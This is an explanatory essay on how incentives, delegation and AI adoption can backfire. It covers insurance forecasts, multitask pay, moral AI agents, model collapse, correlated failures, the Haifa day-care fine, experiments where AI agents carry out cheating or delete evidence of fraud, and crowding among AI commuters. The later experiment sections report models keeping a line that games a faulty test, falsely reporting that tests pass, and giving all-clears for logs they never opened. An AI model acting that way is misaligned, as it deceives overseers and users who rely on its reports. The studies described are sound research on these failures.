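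The fire still destroys $100,000, so the average loss per household is still $1,000. But because of the forecast, households can no longer swap a 1% risk of ruin for a small certain payment, so anyone who dislikes risk would have voted against publishing it. A household can't protect itself by refusing to read the forecast, because the insurer has read it.

The harm depends on when the forecast arrives and what people can do about it. If the households had already signed their policies, the forecast would change nothing. If the owner of the house that was going to burn could replace the faulty wiring, the forecast would prevent the loss. An AI that predicted illness from public data would raise the same question for health insurance. It could save many lives if doctors can treat the illness early, but otherwise it might only help insurers avoid people who are likely to get sick.

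Hirshleifer makes a similar distinction in an example about corn, where the next harvest may be good or bad. When identical people can only trade their existing claims to corn, telling all of them which harvest is coming leaves their expected utility unchanged at 9.537. The news is valuable if they can still decide what to invest in, because they can all prepare for the coming harvest.

If only one person learns which harvest is coming and trades on it, that person's expected utility rises from 9.537 to 10.210, or to 10.883 with speculation. Each trader therefore has a good reason to buy a forecasting system. But if all of them buy it, prices adjust, everyone's expected utility returns to 9.537, and they are worse off by what they paid for the system.

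### Paying for the part that can be measured

Incentives can do damage even with only one employer and one worker. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a model in which a worker has several tasks, or one task with several sides, and the employer can measure some of them much better than others. Because the worker's attention is limited, higher pay for one task draws attention away from the rest.

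Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to tie teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the tests. One South Carolina teacher went further in 1989 and gave students answers to the statewide tests to get a better performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents may be right. The best contract can be a fixed wage, even if the employer has a good objective measure of some of the work and the worker responds strongly to money. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention.

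For example, a programmer divides the day between writing features, which the employer can count, and looking for security flaws, which it cannot. Suppose the value of the day's work is the hours spent on features multiplied by the hours spent on security, because each is worth little without the other. On a fixed wage, the programmer works 8 hours and divides them equally, as the employer asks, so the value is 4 × 4 = 16. When the employer offers a bonus for each feature, the programmer works 10 hours, 9 of them on features, and the value falls to 9 × 1 = 9. The employer gets more than twice as many features but loses 44% of the value.

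The bonus would have done no harm if the programmer had kept 2 hours for security, since 8 × 2 is also 16. It would have helped if the values of the two kinds of work were added rather than multiplied, because 10 hours would then always be better than 8. The example also assumes that the programmer does decent work for a fixed wage. If the programmer did nothing without a bonus, offering one could hardly leave the employer worse off.

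Suppose the company replaces its human supervisor with an automated overseer that tests and scores every feature. The supervisor read only a sample of the code and often misjudged whether it worked. The overseer checks everything and is nearly always right, so it easily meets the "no worse" standard on error rate per act. But the supervisor also occasionally noticed a security flaw, and the programmer never knew when that would happen. If the overseer's score decides the bonus, the programmer's hours move from 4 and 4 to 9 and 1, even though the overseer makes no mistakes. If the programmer is itself an AI system whose developers train it on the score, the pull towards the tests could be even stronger.

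To detect this problem, the company has to inspect a sample of the unscored work before and after the change, because measuring the overseer's accuracy will not reveal it. The company can also use the score only to find bugs, with no reward attached. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. One programmer (or model) would write the features and a different one would look for security flaws, so a bonus for features could no longer take time away from security. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and much of a feature's security depends on how it is written.

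### An AI that can only cooperate

Two papers from 2026 apply this kind of reasoning to AI adoption. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study an option that looks very safe, an AI agent that cannot cheat the people it deals with.

People in the model meet in random pairs, and each person either cooperates or defects. In the paper's numerical example, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If one person defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Some people are selfish and always defect if they can. The others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from cooperating with someone who does the same. But they can't see who is selfish, and with these numbers they cooperate only if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to do so. If only 40% of the population are conditional cooperators,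 everybody therefore defects and earns 1.

Now each person can delegate the decision to one of two free AI agents. The "moral AI" can only cooperate, while the unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Both sides see which agent the other has chosen before they act. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows it will cooperate, and so cooperates too. This makes the moral AI attractive to conditional cooperators, and 70% of them, or 28% of the whole population, choose it. Selfish people never do. Average earnings rise from 1 to about 1.8, and even the users of the moral AI, who sometimes meet a defector and get nothing, earn 1.2 on average.

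Selfish people gain most because they can exploit an agent that cannot retaliate. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time, so conditional cooperators become rarer. The moral AI then meets fewer people who will reward it, and fewer people use it.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | People using the moral AI | Average earnings, conditional cooperators | Average earnings, selfish people |
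|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When conditional cooperators make up 20% of the population, they earn slightly less than they would if the moral AI did not exist, though some still choose it for the satisfaction of cooperating. Their share stops falling at one sixth. By then nobody uses the moral AI, and everyone defects and earns 1, as at the start.

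The lasting loss is therefore the fall in the share of people willing to cooperate, from 40% to about 17%. Without the moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40%, because both types earn the same when everyone defects. The fall would matter if, say, a new law or a reputation system could later have started cooperation with 40% of people willing but not with 17%.

If people can see in only half of their encounters which AI the other side uses, the moral AI is less useful and the share of conditional cooperators stops falling earlier, at one third. A moral AI that occasionally lets its user defect does slightly more damage. If it has a 10% chance of doing so, the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 15.5%, because the chance to defect keeps the AI attractive for longer.

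The result changes most if people may refuse to deal with each other. Suppose either side can walk away after seeing the other's AI, for a payoff between 0 and 3. There is then a stable outcome in which everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Everyone earns 3, and conditional cooperators are no longer at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer's countries were safe for a similar reason, since neither had to disarm unless the other did.

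But the right to refuse does not guarantee this. Other stable outcomes remain in which selfish people earn more, and Ao and Wu cannot say which one a society would reach. If walking away is worth 0.5, the decline could continue until only about 8% of people are conditional cooperators. For an AI company that wanted the good outcome, giving its agents a way to refuse would not be enough, because users would also need to expect each other to use it.

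The least certain part of the model is the slow change in human character. The model assumes that selfishness spreads whenever it is advantageous, and it gives no timescale. The companies that make AI agents may well redesign them many times before anyone's preferences shift. The short-run argument needs much weaker assumptions. Anyone who deals with an agent only once and can see that it cannot defect has a reason to take advantage of it.

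### AI that learns from its own output

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) is about the deterioration of a model when developers train it on text or images that earlier models produced. Unusual examples gradually disappear from the data, and the output becomes less varied and less accurate. If more AI use means more AI output in the next round of training, each user makes the tool slightly worse for everyone.

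In the paper's model, people work in pairs and share the results equally. Each person can work by hand, let an AI do the work, or do nothing. In one of its numerical examples, the effort of working by hand lowers a person's payoff by 2, and the result raises each partner's payoff by 2.25. Each person therefore gains by working even if the other does nothing, so everyone works and ends up with 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5.

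Using the AI takes only 1.5 in effort, and at first its work is just as good. The first person to use it gets 3, so others copy them. But for every 10% of the population that uses the AI, its work is worth 0.1 less to each partner. When half the population uses it, its work is worth 1.75. A user then saves 0.5 in effort but loses 0.5 through poorer results, so nobody gains by switching. Everyone now gets 2.25, less than the 2.5 they got without AI.

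Everyone loses because users count only their own half of the damage, while the partner also loses 0.5 and saves nothing in return. As the table shows, a little AI use would have been good for everyone on average, but nothing in the model keeps use at that level.

| Share of people using AI | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 |
| 12.5% (best possible) | 2.53 |
| 25% | 2.50 |
| 50% (where people end up) | 2.25 |

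Baumann and colleagues prove that if people would do a task without AI, and use of AI settles at a stable mixture of human and AI work, average welfare is always lower than with no AI at all. The result doesn't depend on exactly how quality falls as use grows. They conclude that a stable mixture is not "evidence of healthy complementarity", although many people would see it that way.

The result reverses if nobody would do the task without AI. Baseline welfare is then zero, so AI raises it even when model collapse is severe. Welfare can also rise when everyone switches to AI and collapse is mild. In another of the paper's examples, people save 0.5 in effort and lose 0.4 in quality, a net gain of 0.1. Applying the theorem to transcription, journalism or programming therefore requires knowing what people would do without AI.

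Judging each task separately can still mislead if people carry habits from one task to another. In the paper's model, people use the same method for two tasks, one that AI improves ("busy-work") and one that it harms ("poetry"). If they spend all their time on poetry, AI lowers welfare by 0.12. If they spend half their time on busy-work, the loss grows to about 0.65, because the habit of using AI spreads to the poetry. If they spend more than 62.5% of their time on busy-work, AI raises welfare by 0.8, because without it they would do neither task.

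The paper's abstract goes too far when it predicts that AI adoption will "assuredly and profoundly" reduce welfare unless somebody intervenes, because the theorem behind that prediction rests on an uncertain premise. AI-generated text has spread widely since 2022, yet models have become much better. Any damage from training on AI output has so far been smaller than the gains from other sources, though it is hard to measure whether models would have been better still without it. The paper also assumes that AI work is never better than human work, which is no longer true of many tasks. Where AI remains as good as people and takes less effort, everyone switches to it, so the theorem doesn't apply because it requires a stable mixture of AI and human work.

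### Failing together

A system can also make things worse without anyone changing their behavior if many copies of it fail at once. An average does not show such correlated errors.

In a hypothetical example, 100 benefits offices each have a 5% chance of failing on any given day, independently of the others. A failure might be a batch of wrong decisions. All the offices then adopt the same AI model, which fails on only 3% of days, but in every office at once. A repair team can deal with up to 10 failed offices a day.

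| | Independent offices | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular office fails | 5% | 3% |
| Average number of failures a day | 5 | 3 |
| Chance that more than 10 offices fail | 1.1% | 3% |
| Chance that all 100 offices fail | Practically zero | 3% |
| Average failures a day beyond the team's capacity | 0.018 | 2.7 |

The model is clearly better on the first two rows, and only those rows matter if each failure does the same harm regardless of how many others there are. But if the harm comes mainly from failures that nobody can repair in time, the last row matters most, and the shared model is about 150 times worse on it. The model would have to fail on fewer than one day in 5,000 to do no worse than the independent offices on that measure. Testing it in a single office would not reveal this problem.

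Shared faults do have one advantage, since a single patch may fix the model in all 100 offices. The team's limit of 10 would then no longer apply to the repair, but it would still apply to the wrong decisions the offices had already sent out, which somebody has to find and reverse one at a time.

Correlated errors also take away second chances. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants, independently of one another. A suitable person who applies to all five has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If the employers all buy the same screening model, which wrongly rejects only 10%, each employer halves its error rate, but the applicant's chance of being rejected by all five rises to 1 in 10.

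The employers may also lose. Baumann and colleagues cite a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which a shared hiring algorithm is more accurate for each firm but lowers welfare overall, because the firms compete for the same candidates. Buying from five different companies would restore some of the protection, but how much depends on how often those companies' models reject the same people.

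## Experiments on incentives, delegation and AI assistance

Economic models have to assume how people respond to a new rule or tool. Experiments can measure the response, and in several of them people reacted in ways nobody expected. The oldest experiment in this section doesn't involve AI, but it is a clear example of a seemingly harmless incentive that did harm.

### The day-care fine

In 1998, Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000). The centers closed at four in the afternoon, but some parents came later and a teacher had to wait with their children. Research assistants counted late pickups for four weeks. Six centers, chosen at random, then began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later the six centers dropped the fine without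 explanation, and the assistants kept counting for another four weeks.

Late pickups doubled when parents had to pay a small fine for them, even though the fine cost punctual parents nothing and gave the others a reason to hurry.

| Average late pickups per center each week | Before the fine | First four weeks of the fine | Whole period of the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
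| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The six centers had 202 children. Assuming a separate pickup for each child, the share of late pickups rose from about 1 in 21 to about 1 in 9.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not specify what would happen to a parent who was often late, so parents may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. Suppose a parent thought that one more late pickup carried a 2% risk of losing the place, and would have paid 2,000 shekels to keep it. Being late then had an expected cost of 40 shekels. If the fine convinced the parent that nothing worse would happen, the cost fell to the 10 shekels of the fine. Another explanation is that parents felt guilty about imposing on the teacher before the fine, and afterwards felt they were buying a service.

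The last column of the table is the most troubling for the no-worse argument, because people who propose a trial often promise that they can reverse it if it goes badly. The centers removed the fine entirely, but four weeks later lateness was still more than twice its old level. Both explanations can account for this, since parents would remember what they had learned from the fine after it was gone.

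Some economists thought the result had become famous too easily. Rubinstein (2005), in *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'*, found it hard to believe and asked how the researchers had collected the data. According to extracts published by Econlib, nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy, and Rubinstein could not get permission to talk to the teachers.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment with some changes Rubinstein had suggested. This time the managers agreed that Rubinstein could phone them and ask about it. Lateness again rose in the six centers with a fine and stayed flat in the four without one. In the six centers, it rose further after the fine ended. The new data also covered individual families, and those who had been late most often at the start showed the largest increase. This makes the original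 result more credible, though the same two researchers ran both studies.

Other researchers have had more trouble finding the effect. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a tedious task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money, but a partner had to do extra work. Participants faced no fine, a low fine or a fine proportional to the extra work, with fines paid to the partner. Average performance was the same in all three groups because the fines made people who cared about others less likely to do the task and selfish people more likely to do it. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, so that it could no longer look like compensation, the people who cared about others became more likely to do the task. People asked to imagine a fine in an online survey also tend to say it would make them behave better.

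Fines probably work as intended in most places, and Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a very large one would have ended the lateness. Adding an incentive is most dangerous when people already behave fairly well for reasons other than money, because those reasons are part of the baseline and the incentive can weaken them.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegating a task to a machine looks even safer than imposing a fine, because the user still decides what the machine should do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants in total to test whether people remain as honest when a machine acts for them.

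The first experiments used a standard test of honesty. Each participant watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported the results, and earned one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, so an honest report always earned 35 cents, while a report of ten sixes earned 60. The sums are tiny, but in earlier research cheating on this kind of test predicted fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive sales practices.

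Köbis and colleagues assigned 597 people at random to one of four ways of reporting.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from: honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest | About 50% |
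| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who write rules for the machine have to spell out the lie, for instance by telling it to report a 6 whenever the roll is a 1, whereas people who turn a dial towards profit can get false reports without specifying them. Köbis and colleagues think the vaguer methods make cheating feel less wrong, since people can get the money without having to see themselves as liars. They had not expected honesty to fall so much with explicit rules.

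The 15% honesty rate for the dial is hard to interpret because only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest 14% of the time. But random choice would also have put only 14% of people at "maximize profit", and more than a quarter chose it. The difference between the methods also remained when the researchers measured the size of the exaggeration instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The dial does seem to encourage cheating, although the share of honest people may overstate how much.

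In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the machine groups could report the rolls themselves instead of delegating. About half still delegated, whichever method they had, and those who did were about as dishonest as people who had no choice.

The baseline so far has been a person who does the job alone, but the alternative to a machine is often another person, such as an accountant. To compare the two, researchers had 390 people write instructions in plain English, one set for a human agent and one for GPT-4. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from the machine. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the person who wrote the instructions wanted.

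The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that human and machine agents nearly always followed honest instructions. When the instructions called for full cheating, 42% of human agents complied, compared with 93% for the machine. The gap remained when the researchers secretly swapped the instructions meant for the humans and the machine, so it didn't come from people writing more bluntly to machines.

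Delegating to machines instead of human agents would increase cheating even if nobody became greedier. In this experiment, 55 of the 390 people, or about 14%, asked the machine to cheat fully. At that rate, 1,000 delegated reports would include about 140 such requests. Human agents would carry out about 60 of them and the machine about 130. If machines are so cheap that people delegate three times as often, the machine would carry out nearly 400. Köbis and colleagues make the same point about volume, but add that machines may leave more evidence behind, which could make cheating easier to catch.

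### Who cheats more depends on what counts

The researchers then ran an experiment closer to real life, in which participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their income. The researchers took 35% of the declared income and gave it to the Red Cross, a cause that most participants strongly supported. They dropped 298 of the 993 participants, mainly for writing instructions that made no sense as a request to report income. The remaining 695 again wrote instructions for a human and a machine, and 869 new participants acted as human agents.

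People were slightly greedier with machines here, wanting them to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. When asked to declare nothing, the machine and human agents responded as follows.

| Response to a request for full cheating | Human agents | Machine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Declared all the income | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part of it | 39% | 4% |
| Declared none of it | 26% | 61% |

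The top row shows a tie, with people and machines each refusing to cheat at all about a third of the time. Most reports of this research give the bottom row, in which machines look more than twice as bad. The rows differ because people who gave in often still declared some of the income, whereas machines that gave in nearly always did everything the user wanted.

Most instructions were honest, and machines did slightly better on these, declaring the full income in 94% of cases compared with 90% for human agents, some of whom may have made mistakes. When all the results are weighted by the number of instructions of each kind, machines declared everything in about 84% of cases and people in about 80%, so machines pass the no-worse test if it counts false declarations. But machines also declared nothing in about 8% of cases, compared with about 4% for people. A tax authority that cared about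 the number of false returns could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that cared about the worst returns.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. If an AI tax assistant replaces an accountant willing to go along with a client's cheating, it may do little extra harm. If it replaces people filling in their own forms, the first experiments are more relevant. In those experiments, delegation reduced honesty even when users had to write out every rule.

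### Telling the machine not to

Köbis and colleagues tested whether a warning could solve the problem, trying three on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, the second stated that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting them. Each warning appeared either in the developer's background instructions, which users don't see, or at the end of the user's request.

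Without a warning, Llama complied with 79% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task and the other three models with 98%. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was mostly honest when given any of the warnings. The models other than GPT-4 still complied most of the time unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's request. That warning also worked best in the tax task.

A user who wants to cheat won't add a sentence forbidding it, so the developer has to insert one automatically and know in advance what kind of cheating to forbid. That is easy for die rolls but much harder for a general assistant, which might handle anything from expense claims to product reviews.

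It would be easier to change the choices people are given. After trying all the options, 74% of participants in both the die-roll and the tax experiments said they would rather do such a task themselves next time. Keeping that option available, or making it the default, would probably prevent some of the cheating, and avoiding the profit dial would probably prevent more.

The participants in these experiments were Americans recruited online who played for small sums, and none of them would lose a job for refusing a dishonest request. An accountant whose largest client makes such a request may be less likely to refuse than someone who gives up only a few cents by doing so. If so, the true human baseline is worse than 26% or 42%, and the machine compares better than the experiments suggest.

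### Models from 2026

All four models in these tests are now old, and newer ones vary too much for "AI agents comply" to be a useful summary. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models to monitor staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm, obey its chief executive and protect its profits. In the scenario, an employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to see the chief executive in the basement, and then writes to a colleague about being stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive tells the AI to delete the employee's messages.

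The models deleted them in 105 of 160 runs, but few models were close to that average. Nine complied in at least nine of their ten runs, while o3, GPT-5.2 and both Claude models never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. A company would therefore learn almost nothing from an average for "AI" about the model it planned to use. The test also used a single lurid scenario, and some models may have recognized it as a test.

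Research from autumn 2026 is similarly mixed. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 44 model versions, agents cheated in 1,700 of 2,640 episodes. In *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models simulated tools and asked them to inflate the income on a pay stub for a loan application. The models tried to do so in 14% of trials.

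Incentives affect models as well as people. *DecepEval* (2026) compares neutral versions of 1,532 workplace tasks with versions that add pressure, a reward, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict. The additions made nine leading models more deceptive, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral versions. A developer who tests honesty only in neutral conditions may therefore underestimate how often an agent will deceive when it has a sales target.

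The most encouraging results come from Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. They put 19 models in small teams with a scripted colleague who caused trouble, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or hiding a bad result. To avoid confusing bad behavior with lack of skill, they scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resisted the unsafe shortcut in at least 93% of tests and always reported misconduct. Models with downloadable weights resisted the shortcut in 75% of tests on average.

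Those tests are too different from the die-roll task to compare directly, but they suggest that the best models no longer typically obey dishonest requests blindly. The remaining failures happen in less obvious situations. In one software task, a colleague wants to switch off a required test and asks the model only to approve the change. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs, and in 43% to 48% when at least four teammates backed the request. Claude Fable 5.1 never approved when one colleague asked, but approved in 11% of runs when sixteen teammates backed the change. The two OpenAI models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon never approved.

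When the leading models inherited a session in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record, they corrected the problem 81% of the time, compared with a 97% success rate when they did the same tasks from the start. In one case, a previous model had added a line that gave a deliberately wrong answer so that the program would pass a faulty test. Opus 5.5 noticed that the test was wrong, kept the line anyway, and reported that all tests passed. This matters for the replacement form of the argument because a new system usually takes over the files, habits and mistakes of whoever did the job before.

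### More work for the same checker

One experiment by Wu and colleagues is especially relevant to AI overseers. A model reviews the code and test logs submitted by each member of a team, one of whom has deleted log entries to hide a forbidden edit. The researchers counted a "false all-clear" when the model opened only some of the logs, failed to report the deletion, and still made a claim about all the logs.

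| Teammates to check | False all-clears by Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 8 | 21% |
| 16 | 74% |

In one run, Opus 5.5 opened four of sixteen logs but described the contents of all sixteen. In control runs, the leading models always reported the deletion when they opened the altered log. Their error rate on the logs they opened was therefore very low, and a trial with four teammates would have revealed no problem.

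The calculations for a second checker assumed that an AI misses a fixed share of faults, however many items it has to check. This assumption is roughly right for some models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen logs in every run, and Gemini 4 Argon gave a false all-clear in only 6% of its runs. The assumption is badly wrong for the two Claude models. Human reviewers skim too, and without a human comparison group the experiment can't show whether they would have done better with sixteen logs. But anyone who uses the no-worse argument for an AI overseer should test the AI with the workload it will have in practice.

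A heavy workload also makes models overlook things that are nobody's job. In one task, a model places orders for a university purchasing team when a supplier announces that prices will rise by 9% on Monday. A colleague on leave has an approved order for £18,640 planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, which saved £1,677. Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders. In another task, about a hospital's surgery list, Opus noticed the problem and Astra didn't. Across tasks like these, three leading models stepped in 92% of the time on quiet days and 72% on busy ones.

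A good employee does many small favors that aren't in the job description. If a company compares a machine with that employee only on assigned tasks, it leaves those favors out of the baseline. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes a similar problem, in which paying for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. Here, though, the company misjudges the machine even if the machine's effort never shifts.

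### Tools that people may ignore

In the simplest form of the argument, an optional tool can't slow people down because they will stop using it if it does. To test this, Becker, Rush and colleagues at the research group METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers completed 246 real tasks from those projects, which were randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

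AI increased the time the developers needed by 19%. Before they started, they had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. They could have ignored it whenever it slowed them down, but only if they noticed the slowdown. The proof that an extra option can't hurt holds only if people can tell which option is best. These developers were experts who were being timed on code they knew very well, and a student or patient choosing whether to rely on an AI is unlikely to judge its benefits more accurately.

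The 19% slowdown in METR's trial is out of date, because it was measured with early-2025 tools and coding agents have improved enormously since then. Even at the time, it applied to only one kind of programmer. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) compares it with a controlled experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which the assistant GitHub Copilot made programmers substantially faster, and with field studies by Cui and colleagues, in which the gains depended heavily on context. Part of the slowdown came from the time developers spent reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions. This work is likely to slow people most when they already know the code well, because they have less to gain from a suggestion and stricter standards for accepting it.

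People will probably keep overestimating how much time AI saves them even after the tools stop slowing them down. The error matters less to users once the tools are faster, since someone who saves half an hour and thinks they saved an hour is still better off. But it still matters to a company that decides what to buy by asking its employees.

Much of the burden may also have shifted to other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites a 2025 survey in which most individuals felt that AI had boosted their work, while data from the analytics company Faros AI showed a steep rise in code review time. By May 2026, Faros had data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. These figures come from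 a vendor, not a randomized trial, so other changes at the same companies could explain some of the increase. Percentages can also exaggerate the problem, because a large percentage rise in a small number of incidents may matter less than a modest rise in output.

Suppose an AI tool saves a programmer two hours on a change but makes the change longer and harder to follow, so three colleagues each spend an extra hour reviewing it. The team as a whole then loses an hour. The reviewers can't avoid this by not using AI themselves, because they still have to review their colleagues' AI-generated code. At some companies, AI now generates most of the new code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve.

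A trial like METR's, which randomly assigns whether a developer may use AI on a given task, measures the developer's time and would miss most of this. To measure it, a company would have to give the tool to some whole teams and not to others, then compare everything the teams produced, the hours they spent on review, and the bugs that turned up months later.

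## Experiments with groups of AI agents

An AI agent that chooses as well as a person may still cause trouble when there are thousands of copies of it. Many choices, such as taking a side road to avoid traffic, are good only if not too many others make them. Differences between people reduce this problem, but copies of one model tend to do the same thing given the same information. Agents also react to each other over time, so a group of them may settle into behavior that nobody asked for.

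### Fifty commuters and one warning

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 AI agents the same daily commute and a choice of two identical roads. Travel time on each road was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers using it, so the trip took 60 minutes if drivers split evenly and 100 if they all chose the same road. Each agent was a separate call to OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini. It received the rules and its own last five trips, but could not see what the others were choosing. Most agents also received one of three versions of a traffic broadcast. The researchers ran each condition ten times, for 60 simulated days each time.

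| Morning broadcast | Average trip (minutes) | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Nearly all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | Many changed roads, in smaller swings |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 | Stayed close to an even split |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers would see it and switch | 95 | About 96% crowded onto one road |

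The one-sentence warning discouraged the switch it predicted. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the crowded road took 95 minutes, and any agent on it could have cut its trip to 26 minutes if it alone had switched. Agents rarely switched, although their own records showed one slow trip after another. The few that reached the other road usually went back the next day. All ten runs continued to day 100, and the jam lasted in every one.

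Any one of these agents would have seemed sensible in an interview. In one run, 89% of their explanations mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, and many people reason the same way. When 120 people played in groups of 20 with the same warning, 47 of the 119 who answered a questionnaire said they usually avoided the recommended road because they expected others to take it. Another 38 said they usually took the road that looked faster. The human groups averaged 62 minutes, about what they would have averaged by choosing roads with a coin toss, while groups of 20 agents averaged 96.

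The most likely explanation is that people's behavior varied more than the agents' did. Some people followed the tip nearly every day and others hardly ever, and they mostly kept to their habits. Among the agents, 98 out of 100 followed it on fewer than a tenth of days.

### Who bore the delay

Ezaki and colleagues then put 240 more people into 24 mixed groups of 20 drivers and gave each group the same warning. The people knew that some of the other drivers were AI, but not how many.

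| Drivers in each group | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | Average trip, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 44 | 80 | 71 |

With five agents, the "no worse than what people already do" argument clearly holds. If a city ran a trial in which a quarter of drivers used agents, it would find no difference between those drivers and the rest, and almost no effect on traffic. But with 15 agents, the people spent 44 minutes on the road and the agents spent 80.

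The people had adapted about as well as they could. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents' trips last 80 minutes and the people's last 40. People followed the tip 65% of the time when there were five agents and 91% of the time when there were 15. They seem to have learned this from their own trips, because they were poor at guessing the number of agents. On average, they put the share of AI players at 63% when it was 25%, and at 69% when it was 75%.

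If agents drive for clients, the clients bear the delay. Comparing users with non-users would reveal this harm, unlike in Braess's paradox. The group average of 71 minutes would not show how unequally the drivers shared the delay.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before answering, it averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning instead of 92. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road even with the bare tip and averaged 92 minutes. A routine upgrade could therefore bring back a jam that an earlier test had ruled out.

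The instructions may also have contributed to the crowding, since every prompt asked the agents to consider how other drivers might react. In the mixed groups, the researchers assigned people in order of arrival, starting with the groups that needed the most people, so the groups may have differed in ways besides the number of agents. Still, crowding increased with the number of agents in all eight sets of groups.

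Small changes would prevent most of the harm. In groups of 20 agents, the average travel time was 65 minutes when only five agents got the warning and the rest got yesterday's travel times, compared with 71 minutes when nobody got the warning and 95 when everybody did. If each of the 50 agents in the original experiment had tossed a coin, the average would have been about 61 minutes.

### How often different models make the same mistake

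The commuters in each all-AI group were copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes. For every pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On a larger Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using several of the best models may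 therefore be a poor way to get independent opinions.

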